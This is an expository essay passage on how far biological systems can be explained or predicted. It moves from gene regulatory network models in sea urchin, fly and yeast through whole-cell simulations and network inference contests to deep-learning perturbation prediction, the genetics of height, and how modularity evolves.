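*Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (Peter, Faure and Davidson, 2012) turned the whole map, which by then had about 50 genes, into a Boolean model, in which every gene is either on or off. A computer applied each gene's rule hour by hour in four regions of the embryo, up to hour 30, when the embryo starts to fold. The model also included the proteins the mother leaves in the egg, and which regions touch each other at each stage. It used a three-hour delay for almost every link. The group had calculated this figure in 2003 from the rates at which sea urchin cells make RNA and protein, so it was not adjusted to fit the expression patterns.

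The researchers compared the model's results with the observed activity of 33 genes in four regions, which makes 132 combinations of gene and region. Davidson's *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development* (2013) reports that the model got 130 of these (98%) right for hours 18 to 30. An hourly comparison over 2,772 points also showed very few significant discrepancies. According to the Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), the model switched on *bm1/2/4* in a region where the embryo does not, and kept *wnt8* on for too long. Both errors probably come from controls that nobody had found yet.

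The percentage includes easy matches, such as a gene that stays off in a region throughout and that the model never turns on there. Davidson's group also wrote the rules from experiments on the same genes in the same species. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence that the map is nearly complete, which is how Peter and colleagues interpreted it, and weaker evidence of how well the model would predict something unfamiliar. But a good fit was not guaranteed, since the model no longer matched the data well when the researchers changed the delay from three hours to four.

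Simulated interventions were a harder test. When the researchers removed the Delta signal from the cells that will build the skeleton, *gcm* and *gatae* were no longer active in the neighbouring mesoderm, and several gut genes came on there instead, as happens in real embryos. When they made the gene *pmar1* active everywhere, the whole simulated embryo turned into one type of cell, as a real one does. The third test simulated a 1935 experiment in which the embryologist Sven Hörstadius moved the future skeleton cells to the opposite end of the embryo and got a second complete gut. The researchers gave the cells at that end of the model the starting proteins of skeleton cells. The cells around them then formed three rings, with the gene activity of mesoderm, front gut and rear gut.

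I doubt a mere summary of the normal embryo could do this, because those cells don't normally become any of these tissues.

But all three results were already known, so a fairer test of the model is its predictions for genes that nobody had yet tested in the Delta experiment.

Engineers use a clock to make digital chips follow on-or-off rules. Nobody designed the sea urchin embryo to follow such rules, so it is surprising that they work there. Davidson gives several reasons why they do. A gene switches on long before the protein that controls it reaches its final level, so the exact level matters little. Genes in neighbouring regions repress one another, which keeps the boundaries sharp, and feedback within cells evens out random variation.

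The rules explain only part of an embryo's development. They specify which genes are active in the future gut, but not the forces that fold a sheet of cells into a tube. Deichmann reports that later researchers criticised the approach for neglecting tissue mechanics and for leaving out quantities, which become crucial where feedback is strong.

### A fly network that tolerates many different numbers

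The fruit fly embryo has 14 segments, and a group of genes called the segment polarity network marks the front and back of each one. In 2000 George von Dassow and his colleagues asked whether the known links between five of these genes and their products were enough to maintain the pattern. They built a model that used continuous quantities instead of on-or-off rules. *Simulated fly segmentation* (Genome Biology, 2000) reports that the final model had 136 linked equations and nearly 50 adjustable parameters, such as how fast each protein breaks down. Nobody knew the real values of these parameters, so the researchers drew values at random from wide ranges.

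With the known links alone, the researchers found no set of values that worked. In the embryo, a stripe of cells with *wingless* active lies directly in front of a stripe with *engrailed* active. The Wingless protein spreads in both directions and switches on *engrailed* in neighbouring cells, so in the model *engrailed* came on at both sides of the *wingless* stripe instead of only behind it. The researchers added two links to break the symmetry. There was good evidence for the first, which let *wingless* activate itself, but only suggestive evidence for the second, which let a fragment of a protein called Ci repress *engrailed*.

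The new model produced the right pattern for 1,192 of 240,000 random sets of values, about 1 in 200. That may sound like a poor result, but a set contains 48 values, and all of them have to be acceptable together. If each has the same independent chance $p$ of being acceptable, then

$$p^{48} \approx \frac{1}{200}, \qquad p \approx 0.9$$

so a random choice of any one value has about a 90% chance of being compatible with the pattern. If each parameter had to lie within a particular tenth of its range, only one set in $10^{48}$ would work. Even when the researchers started the model from a very blurred pattern, about 1 set in 5,000 succeeded.

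In *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*, Ingolia (2004) explained where this tolerance comes from. Some gene products boost their own production, so a cell can settle into either of two stable states. This happens only if the feedback parameters satisfy certain inequalities. Ingolia showed that the pattern cannot form without these two stable states. The inequalities also predict well which random parameter sets will succeed, so checking them can replace much of a blind search through the model's 48 parameters.

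The repaired model's success does not prove that the repair was correct. *Shape, Size, and Robustness* analyses an alternative that omits the two added feedback links and includes another protein, Sloppy-paired. It also finds that the original network is particularly vulnerable to changes in certain combinations of parameters, which the average of 90% does not show. The first model's failure may be the more secure finding, because it showed that biologists' list of links was incomplete before anyone knew which links were missing.

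### Four genes without separate modules

An earlier step in the fly's development is harder to divide into separate parts. Before the segment polarity genes become active, four "gap genes" called *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant* turn on in broad, overlapping bands along the embryo. They respond to proteins from the mother that are more concentrated at one end than the other, and they repress one another. The genes are so few and so densely linked that no group is distinct from the rest. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, add that attempts to explain the system through network motifs have consistently failed.

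They looked for dynamical modules instead, groups of genes that together produce a particular behaviour over time. Such groups can share members. The researchers started with a mathematical model fitted to detailed measurements of the four genes. At each position along the embryo, they removed one gene from the model and checked whether the others still behaved correctly. In each of three regions, one gene made no difference:

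| Distance from the front end | Gene not needed | Remaining circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* |

All three circuits have the same wiring. Two of the genes strongly repress each other, which tends to leave one on and the other off. Weaker repression also runs in a circle through all three genes, which tends to switch them on in turn. Biologists call this an AC/DC circuit, and it can act as a switch or an oscillator depending on how strong its links are.

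That explains why the two halves of the embryo behave differently. In front of a point 52% of the way along, the edges of the bands stay where they are because the circuit there acts as a switch. Behind that point, the bands slowly move forward because each cell starts to cycle from one gap gene to the next, though the cycle dies away before it is complete. The middle circuit sets the boundary between these behaviours. It is close to a bifurcation, a point where a small change in the strength of a link produces a different kind of behaviour. Verd and colleagues think this is why some features of the pattern changed more easily than others as flies, midges and mosquitoes evolved.

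This is a functional decomposition, even though *Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits and has no single role. Thompson's simulated 4 kHz oscillator was similarly explained by its signals and not by separate blocks of gates. But Verd and colleagues' task was somewhat easier because only some of the gap genes are active in any one place, so the circuits overlap on the wiring diagram but are largely separate in space. If all three ran in the same cell at the same time, removing genes one by one would not have separated them so neatly.

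The removals were also simulated in a model, and more than one model can fit the fly data. *Inferring Drosophila gap gene regulatory network* examines 101 circuits that other researchers had fitted to gap gene measurements. All of them reproduced the pattern accurately, but their wiring differed. Most links were consistently activating, repressing or absent across the circuits, so the data narrow down the wiring but don't fully determine it. Verd and colleagues used a model whose mechanisms biologists had checked extensively against other evidence, which supports it better than the fit alone.

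Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017), in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, used a computer to survey circuits that can switch between two functions and in which every gene is necessary for both. They called a circuit hybrid if its wiring contains two simpler, overlapping circuits, one for each function, and emergent if it contains no such pair. According to Verd and colleagues, who place the gap genes near the emergent end, most of the circuits fell in between. The survey covers possible circuits, not just those that have evolved, so it can't show how common each kind is in real embryos. It does mean that failing to find separate modules in a diagram is weak evidence that a network has no explanation.

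### The same output from different wiring

In yeast, the wiring of one set of genes changed but its function did not. Yeast cells come in two mating types, **a** and α, and certain genes have to be on in **a** cells and off in α cells. In baker's yeast, these genes are on unless something represses them. The α cells make the protein α2, which shuts the genes down together with Mcm1, a protein present in both types. *Post-Transcriptional Control of Mating-Type Gene Expression during Gametogenesis in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports seven genes under this control, most of them important for mating by **a** cells.

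In 2006 Annie Tsong and her colleagues showed that in the ancestors of baker's yeast, the **a**-type genes were off unless an activator switched them on, and only **a** cells made the activator. In baker's yeast the genes are on unless α2 is present. Under both rules, the genes are on in **a** cells and off in α cells. *Evolution* (2006), a commentary in *Nature*, describes the logical output as unchanged although the molecular mechanism had "diverged remarkably".

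Yeast could make this change without any generation losing the ability to mate. A gene that needs the activator and also responds to the repressor is still on in **a** cells and off in α cells. Once both controls are in place, the gene can stop needing the activator. Baker, Booth and colleagues (2012) traced the transition in *Protein modularity, cooperative binding, and hybrid regulatory states underlie transcriptional network diversification*. They found that it used features the ancestral network already had, including its proteins' ability to bind to one another as well as to DNA.

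This is a problem for anyone who looks for a purpose in the wiring. An engineer who saw only baker's yeast might look for the advantage of a repressor over an activator, but there may be none. The repressor could be there because of the order in which mutations happened. The explanation of what the circuit does still holds, since the genes mark out **a** cells under either arrangement. But showing that a link does a job doesn't show that the job required that link. Wiring isn't a safe guide to function either, since one wiring pattern can have many functions, as Payne and Wagner found in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*.

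Saying that genes in two species have the "same output" can also hide differences in amount. Baker's yeast makes fewer than one RNA copy of the gene *GAL1* per ten cells when it grows on glucose, and about 35 copies per cell on galactose. *Transcriptional rewiring over evolutionary timescales changes quantitative and qualitative properties* compares how different species control such genes and finds that rewiring changed how the genes respond. In starfish, *foxa* represses the same target genes as in sea urchins, but Deichmann reports that, among sea urchins and their relatives, evolution has extensively rewired parts of the network that Davidson had expected to stay fixed.

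### How far the explanations reach

The three embryo networks are strong on different grades of understanding.

| Grade | Sea urchin endomesoderm | Fly segment polarity | Fly gap genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts that matter | About 50 genes, nearly complete | Five genes suffice in a model with two added links | Four genes and the mother's proteins |
| Giving the parts roles | A logical rule for each gene | Feedback holds each cell in its state | Roles belong to overlapping circuits |
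| Predicting behaviour | On or off each hour, and after three interventions | The pattern, for many possible parameter values | The bands' positions over time |
| Knowing the physical mechanism | Binding sites for some links; few quantities | Rates unknown | Strengths fitted, not measured |
| Setting bounds | None | A necessary condition, within the model | None |

Researchers have since written logical models of other embryos. *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification* covers four tissues in the fruit fly and reproduces the main features of more than twenty known mutants, compared with three interventions for the sea urchin. *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* models a sea squirt in a similar way. In this model, the gene *Nodal* stays off in a normal 16-cell embryo but turns on in one half if the embryo sits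 in water containing a certain signal protein, as it does in real embryos. The sea urchin map has changed little, and EchinoWiki's *Davidson Lab Gene Regulatory Networks* dates the last update of the public version to 2014.

Mammalian blood cells are harder to explain. The immunologist Ellen Rothenberg, whose work Deichmann describes, found Davidson's approach useful for studying how stem cells become T cells, a type of immune cell. But this process takes much longer than the first day of a sea urchin's life, its timing varies widely, and chance affects which type a cell becomes. The amount of a transcription factor also matters, not just its presence. The Runx factors could bind at about a million places in the DNA, but they occupy roughly 10,000 in early T cells and a different 10,000 in B cells, depending on which other proteins are there and how tightly the DNA is packed.

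## How much of a whole cell can be explained or predicted?

Davidson's sea urchin map covers fewer than 1% of the genes active in the early embryo. Biologists chose to study the circuit it describes, like the chemotaxis system and the arabinose genes, because they thought they could explain it. Their success with these circuits doesn't show how much they could explain of a whole cell, which includes parts nobody would have chosen to study.

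### A cell with almost nothing to spare

In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and his colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute built JCVI-syn3.0, which still has the smallest genome of any bacterium that can grow by itself in a nutrient broth. They began with a synthetic genome of 901 genes, copied from a bacterium that infects goats, and removed nearly everything the cell could lose without dying or growing much more slowly. That left 473 genes, 438 for proteins and 35 for RNA. The cell divides about every three hours, compared with every hour for its natural relative.

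The experiment gave biologists a nearly complete list of the genes that matter, but Hutchison and his colleagues could not assign a specific function to 149 of them, almost a third. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) divides these genes into two groups. For 84, biologists knew the general kind of protein, such as the class of reaction it speeds up. For about 65, the function was completely unknown.

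The list has since become shorter. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) took an engineering approach, asking which jobs a growing cell must do and which genes might do them. Some of the overlooked jobs were routine, such as disposing of toxic by-products and damaged proteins. When Mushegian and colleagues began their own search, 56 proteins still had no informative label. They compared the proteins' sequences, and the shapes predicted by the program AlphaFold, with databases of known proteins. They found a revealing resemblance for 16 but could suggest nothing about the other 40, which make up 9% of the cell's proteins.

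However, six of the 16 look like known enzymes but lack the amino acids those enzymes need to work, so the resemblance doesn't show what they do. The cell grows badly or not at all without five of these six, so those five presumably do something else, but nobody knows what.

Several others resemble bacterial toxins and antitoxins. Many bacteria carry such genes in pairs, one for a long-lasting toxin and one for a short-lived antitoxin, so a daughter cell that fails to inherit the pair dies. Deleting an antitoxin gene can therefore kill a cell by releasing the toxin, even if the antitoxin contributes nothing to growth. JCVI-syn3.0 already lacks one such toxin gene, but losing the matching antitoxin gene still harms the cell, which suggests that the antitoxin has another function. Mushegian and colleagues also point out that disrupting some genes may do harm only by affecting a neighbouring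 gene. Earlier experiments found signs of this in or near four of the genes. Even the list of parts that matter, which is the most basic grade of understanding, is therefore a little uncertain.

### Assembling a cell from 28 models

Biologists tried to simulate a whole cell before they knew what every gene does. In *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012) modelled the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a human pathogen with 525 genes. They split the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA, making proteins and breaking down nutrients. They built and tested a separate submodel of each, using whatever mathematics suited it.

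For metabolism they used flux-balance analysis. In its usual form, the modeller writes every known reaction into a table $S$, which records how many molecules of each substance a reaction makes or uses up. A computer then looks for the set of reaction rates $v$ that solves

$$\max_{v}\ \text{growth}(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Sv=0,\quad l\le v\le u$$

The condition $Sv=0$ means that no substance piles up or runs out, and $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest rates each reaction can have. The method needs few measured rates because it assumes that the cell grows as fast as it can. That is a reasonable guess about an optimised system, but it relies on what selection favours and doesn't explain how the cell controls its reaction rates.

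The submodels are joined through 16 shared variables, as *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* explains. These hold the state of the cell, including the number of copies of each molecule and the position of each protein on the DNA. If $x$ is this state and $\Delta_i$ the change that process $i$ makes in one second, the model in outline is

$$x(t+1\text{ s})=x(t)+\sum_{i=1}^{28}\Delta_i\bigl(x(t)\bigr)$$

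Within each second, the model runs each of its 28 processes independently of the others. This resembles Simon's idea that the parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently over short times. But a modeller can split almost any system this way if the steps are short enough, so the method's success is only weak evidence that the cell itself consists of 28 modules.

The model uses about 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, according to the review *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. The published values sometimes conflicted. For example, the measured amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of the calculated weight of one chromosome. Karr and colleagues had to reconcile such conflicts by hand. They also used the cell's doubling time and chemical composition to build the model, so a good match on those shows only that the model's parts are consistent with one another.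 The model also came close to measurements of how quickly sugar moves through the metabolism and how protein and RNA counts vary, which is better evidence for it.

Karr and colleagues also simulated the loss of each gene, and the results agreed with experiments 79% of the time on whether the cell could live without that gene. Answering "essential" for every gene would be about as accurate, because about 370 of the bacterium's 476 protein-coding genes (78%) are essential, by an estimate that Mushegian and colleagues cite. However, that approach would never identify a gene that the cell can live without.

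The simulation was more useful for explaining cell behavior. In simulated cells, the wait before DNA copying began varied a great deal, but the length of the whole cycle varied less. Cells that started late had accumulated more of the building blocks of DNA during the wait, so they copied their DNA faster. The regularity comes from two processes sharing a supply of these building blocks, not from a separate timing mechanism, so studying either process alone would not have revealed it.

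Larger cells are much harder to model completely. In 2020 Derek Macklin and his colleagues published a model of *E. coli* that included about 43% of the genes with well-understood functions. When they put published measurements into it, the simulated ribosomes and RNA-making enzymes could not produce enough for the cell to divide as fast as real cells do. At least some of the measurements, or the assumptions that connected them, had to be wrong, and looking at each experiment separately would not have revealed the problem.

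### Simulating the minimal cell

A team led by Zaida Luthey-Schulten at the University of Illinois has modelled JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier version of the minimal cell with 19 genes restored. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Zane Thornburg and others on the team gave the metabolic reactions explicit rates, so they did not have to assume that the cell maximises its growth. They took the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes from images of frozen cells. The simulated cell doubled in about the time a real one takes. The simulation also produced the lifetimes of the cell's RNA molecules without needing them as inputs.

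*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026) simulates the cell in three dimensions through a complete cycle of about 100 minutes, including division. The model reproduces the measured ratio of DNA near where copying starts to DNA near where it ends, and it predicts how unequally two daughter cells share their mother's contents. But it uses microscope images to constrain how the cell grows and changes shape, so it explains less about why the cell divides as it does than about what happens inside it during the process.

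A whole-cell model cannot include a function that nobody has proposed. Deleting a gene of unknown function therefore barely changes the simulated cell, though the same deletion may stop a real cell from growing. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* calls a full account of all the parts unrealistic at present, because some functions are unknown and because biologists know too little about how a cell coordinates its genes overall.

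### Recovering the wiring from data

Whole-cell models rely on interactions that biologists worked out one at a time. Inferring the network by computer from measurements of gene activity alone would be much quicker. In 2010, the DREAM5 competition tested whether this was possible, and *Wisdom of Crowds for Robust Gene Network Inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reported the results.

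Each team received tables of gene activity under hundreds of conditions and a list of the transcription factors. They had to rank all possible links from the most to the least likely. The organisers revealed only afterwards that one of the networks was simulated, while others came from *E. coli* and baker's yeast. They then compared the rankings with links that were already known. One measure uses precision, the share of predicted links that are real, and recall, the share of real links that the prediction includes:

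$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all real links}}$$

Going down a ranking raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. *BRANE Cut* gives the sizes of the networks, and *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* lists scores for GENIE3, one of the strongest methods of the time:

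| | Simulated network | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 1,643 | 4,511 | 5,950 |
| Transcription factors | 195 | 334 | 333 |
| Conditions | 805 | 805 | 536 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| Chance of ranking a real link above a false one | 81% | 62% | 52% |

The method did barely better than chance in yeast. A note from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, *Wisdom of crowds in network inference* (2012), says that methods did well on *E. coli*, while *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential* calls most of them very poor, since none scored above 0.15. Combining the teams' answers helped. Marbach and colleagues used the combined predictions to draw a network of about 1,700 links for *E. coli* and expected about half of the links to be real. They tested 53 new links in the laboratory and found support for 23.

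Predictions were worse for yeast, probably in part because yeast cells often modify transcription factors after making them, so the amount of a factor's RNA is a poor guide to how active the factor is. The list of known regulatory links in yeast was also incomplete, so some correct predictions were counted as wrong.

Much of the trouble in *E. coli* came from the kind of data, because when two genes rise and fall together, either could control the other, or a third gene could control both. *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential* examined the *E. coli* experiments in which a known gene had been deliberately switched off or turned up. Methods that used the identity of that gene scored between 0.30 and 0.38, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for methods that didn't. Davidson's group had relied on the same kind of knowledge when they blocked sea urchin genes one by one.

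Good predictions do not require a correct map of a network's links either. *Network topology and parameter estimation* describes another DREAM contest, in which teams reliably predicted how three proteins would change over time under new conditions. But when the teams had to find three links missing from a network, none got more than one right.

### Switching genes off

One can also try to predict the outcome of an experiment without working out the wiring, such as how switching off one gene changes the activity of all the others. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of single cells in the hope of doing this. These networks are called foundation models because each is meant to serve many purposes.

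Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with some deliberately crude predictions. They used an experiment on human leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The crude method simply added the two separate effects. If $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are the activity levels after turning up gene A or gene B, measured on a logarithmic scale, and $y^{\varnothing}$ the levels in untreated cells, it predicts

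$$\hat y^{AB}=y^{A}+y^{B}-y^{\varnothing}$$

Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which uses no data on pairs. The sum cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that differs unexpectedly from their separate effects added up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested these cases separately and found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a responding gene, about 4%. None of the models identified these interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

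The 4% figure is lower than one might expect in such a tangled network, partly because many genes hardly respond to either change and small interactions are hard to distinguish from noise.

For single genes absent from the training data, the crude method was a linear model:

$$\hat Y=GWP^{T}+b$$

Each row of $G$ describes a responding gene with a few numbers, and each row of $P$ does the same for a gene that the experimenter switches off. $W$ connects the two, and $b$ is the average response. No deep learning model consistently beat this linear model, or even $b$ alone. The most accurate predictions came from the linear model when $P$ came from a similar experiment on a different type of cell. Data on interventions helped much more than the huge collections of undisturbed cells used to train the foundation models.

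The study used only four datasets, all from cancer or other laboratory cell lines, but others have reached similar results with different data. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that beat the leading deep learning methods.

The main reply is about how predictions are scored. Suppose that switching off a gene changes 30 other genes out of 10,000. An error averaged over all 10,000 hardly depends on whether a model got those 30 right, and a model that predicts strong effects risks a penalty when it is wrong. Predicting the average is therefore safe but of little use to a biologist. However, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated their test on the most strongly affected genes and got the same overall result. Newer comparisons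 have still found measures on which foundation models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual competition in 2025 to test such predictions on new data. Teams had to predict the effects of switching off genes in human embryonic stem cells, and Arc scored them on three measures. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that on one of these, the mean error across all genes, almost every model did worse than a baseline that predicted the average response. The scoring did not penalise teams for falling below that baseline, so the leaders ignored this measure and concentrated on the other two.

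One of those measured whether each predicted effect was closest to the right experiment, and a team could raise it just by exaggerating all its predictions. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by a participant writing as claudiachu99, also describes teams that raised their scores by submitting treated and untreated cells in different units. Layzell had a similar problem when his score for oscillators rewarded circuits that acted as radios. The winning entry combined deep learning with simple statistics, and Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a method first described in 1970 finished fifteenth.

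The second competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) reports that teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen only undisturbed examples. They could train on any other data, and Arc used six measures instead of three. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won in November with a score of 0.4399. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using public data from 128 studies.

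Both teams started from experiments that had switched off the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the results to suit the new cell, rather than working out its response from first principles. Of the 300 genes in the test, 298 already appeared in such data. This approach is sensible, but any understanding of the new cell would have to show in the adjustment, which was the weak point. The ten best models in the preliminary round predicted responses that were too alike across cell types, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 compared with 0.55 for the real responses. Illumina's model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, when only 22 to 44 usually did.

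On 1 December 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They trained a language model, CellGemma, on 564 million cells and had it predict only how each response differs from the average one. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Across 32 tests, CellGemma achieved 49% of what was possible within that limit on a measure of changes in gene activity, compared with 33% when the average response was used as the prediction.

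The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also used CellGemma to search for compounds that would make cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. In laboratory tests of compounds absent from the training data, some worked, though the effect differed between cell lines. These were predictions of effects nobody had measured, but they came without an explanation because CellGemma is itself a large trained network.

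### When very many genes matter a little

The traits of a whole organism raise a further difficulty. Geneticists compare the DNA of large numbers of people and estimate how much each common variant adds to a trait such as height. A person's predicted height is then a sum,

$$\hat h=\mu+\sum_{j}\beta_j x_j$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the person carries, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of one copy. Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard estimated in 2017 that more than 100,000 variants affect height, typically by a fraction of a millimetre each. These variants are spread over most of the genome, and most have no obvious connection with growth.

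Their explanation is the omnigenic model. A modest number of "core" genes affect the trait directly. But the cell's regulatory network is so densely connected that almost any gene active in the relevant tissue has some slight influence on the core genes. If $\alpha_{jk}$ is the effect of variant $j$ on the activity of core gene $k$, and $\gamma_k$ the effect of that gene on the trait, then

$$\beta_j\approx\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{core}}\alpha_{jk}\,\gamma_k$$

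Each $\alpha_{jk}$ may be tiny, but there are so many variants that together they account for most of the inherited differences between people.

Naomi Wray and her colleagues objected in 2018 that people can reach the same diagnosis of a common disease by different biological routes, and that there may be no clear line between core genes and the rest. The model is also hard to test, because most individual effects on core genes are too small to measure.

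Luke O'Connor and his colleagues gave a different reason for the long lists in 2019. Natural selection keeps variants with large harmful effects rare, so the genes that matter most contribute less to the common differences between people than one would expect. A large number of less important genes account for the rest. If this is right, a list of 100,000 variants describes how people differ but may be little help in estimating how many genes one would need to explain how a body grows.

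Later data support parts of both views. In a study of 5.4 million people, Loïc Yengo and his colleagues (2022) found that 12,111 variants account for nearly all of the influence of common variants on height in people of European ancestry. These variants lie in segments that cover about 21% of the genome. Nasa Sinnott-Armstrong, Pritchard and others (2021) studied simpler traits, such as the level of urate in the blood. The variants with the strongest effects were near genes already known to help make or transport the substance, but thousands of variants with weak effects elsewhere accounted for most of the inherited variation.

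### Missing data, missing theory and long descriptions

More measurements of kinds biologists already know how to make would fix some of these failures. The *E. coli* network became much easier to recover when the methods' input included which gene an experimenter had changed. Illumina's large lead in 2026 also suggests that more measurements would help, since Illumina (2026) attributes the lead to its own atlas of cells with disrupted genes.

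In other cases, biologists have the data but don't know how to reason from them. They have the complete sequence of the minimal cell and a predicted shape for each of its proteins, but no theory for working out what a protein does in the cell from its shape. The teams in the 2026 competition likewise had detailed profiles of the undisturbed cells, but could not work out from them what would make each type respond in its own way. More data might let a model predict these responses before anyone has a theory that explains them, so a better score would not by itself show that anyone had found one.

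Some behaviour may also have no short description, so that any accurate account would be about as long as a list of the parts. Height is the closest example. The rule for predicting it is simple, because one only has to add up the effects of genetic variants, but there are thousands of variants and no single one has much effect. The sum predicts about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but it doesn't show how nearly all of the variants affect height.

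A shorter account may exist even when the only known one is a long list. Exact adaptation in *E. coli*, for example, depends on many reactions, but the formula for its steady state fits on one line. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string of symbols, so failing to find a shorter account is evidence that none exists, but not proof. Pritchard's group has itself tried to shorten such lists. In 2025 Mineto Ota and his colleagues combined genetic data on blood traits with experiments that switched off genes one at a time, and traced many of the effects through a smaller number of groups of genes that the cell controls together.

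## When does selection or training produce separate modules?

Separate groups of parts, such as the gene groups that Ota and his colleagues used, make a system easier to explain. Computer simulations of evolution usually produce non-modular designs, although Simon's watchmaker parable suggests that evolution should favour separate parts. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain that this happens because non-modular designs for a given task far outnumber modular ones and usually score slightly better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one connection almost always raises the score.

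Modules appear and last only if something other than a good score on one task favours them. Researchers have mostly tested two possible factors, goals that keep changing and a penalty on connections.

### Scoring a network for modules

The usual measure of modularity, called Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number that chance would put there. Suppose a network has $L$ connections and an analyst divides its nodes into groups. If group $s$ has $l_s$ connections inside it, and its nodes have $d_s$ connection ends in total, then

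$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the ends of the connections were joined at random. A program searches for the division with the highest Q, and that value of Q is the network's score.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the 14 ends. Dividing the network into the two triangles gives

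$$Q=2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=\frac{6}{7}-\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.36$$

A sparse network can score well without having any real modules. A plain ring of twelve nodes, cut into three arcs of four, has a Q of 0.42, although no part of the ring differs from any other. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon therefore used a normalised score,

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

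where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average for random networks whose nodes have the same numbers of connections, and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest value such a network can reach. A network no more modular than chance scores about 0, and the most modular one possible scores 1. The ring doesn't score above 0, because random networks with two connections per node are also made of rings.

These scores are harder to interpret for a neural network, whose connections have strengths and signs. Researchers have to choose how to turn the weights into a graph, and no method is obviously right. Two strong connections between groups of neurons can cancel each other out, so that the groups hardly affect each other even though the graph shows a close link. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but it may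 change a score based on the weights.

Measuring shared information instead can also mislead, because two parts that never communicate can still carry much the same information if both retain most of the input. No score of this kind shows what a group does. The fly's gap genes have no separate groups in their wiring, but Verd and colleagues could still explain them.

### Goals that change but keep their parts

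In 2005 Kashtan and Alon reported that modules evolve spontaneously if selection keeps switching between tasks that combine the same subtasks in different ways. They called this "modularly varying goals".

One experiment evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The two goals were

$$G_1=(x\oplus y)\land(w\oplus z),\qquad G_2=(x\oplus y)\lor(w\oplus z)$$

Both goals depend on whether $x$ differs from $y$ and whether $w$ differs from $z$, and they differ only in how these two results are combined. When $G_1$ was the goal throughout, evolution typically produced compact circuits without modules, such as one with ten gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, a typical circuit had eleven gates in three modules. Two modules each compared a pair of inputs, and the third combined their results. After each switch, a few mutations in the third module were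 enough to adapt the circuit to the new goal.

The other experiment used small neural networks with an artificial retina of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and a slightly different set on the right half counted as a right object. The fixed goal was to report whether both objects were present. The switching goals alternated between this task and reporting whether at least one object was present. The fixed goal again produced networks with low modularity. Switching produced networks with one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined their answers.

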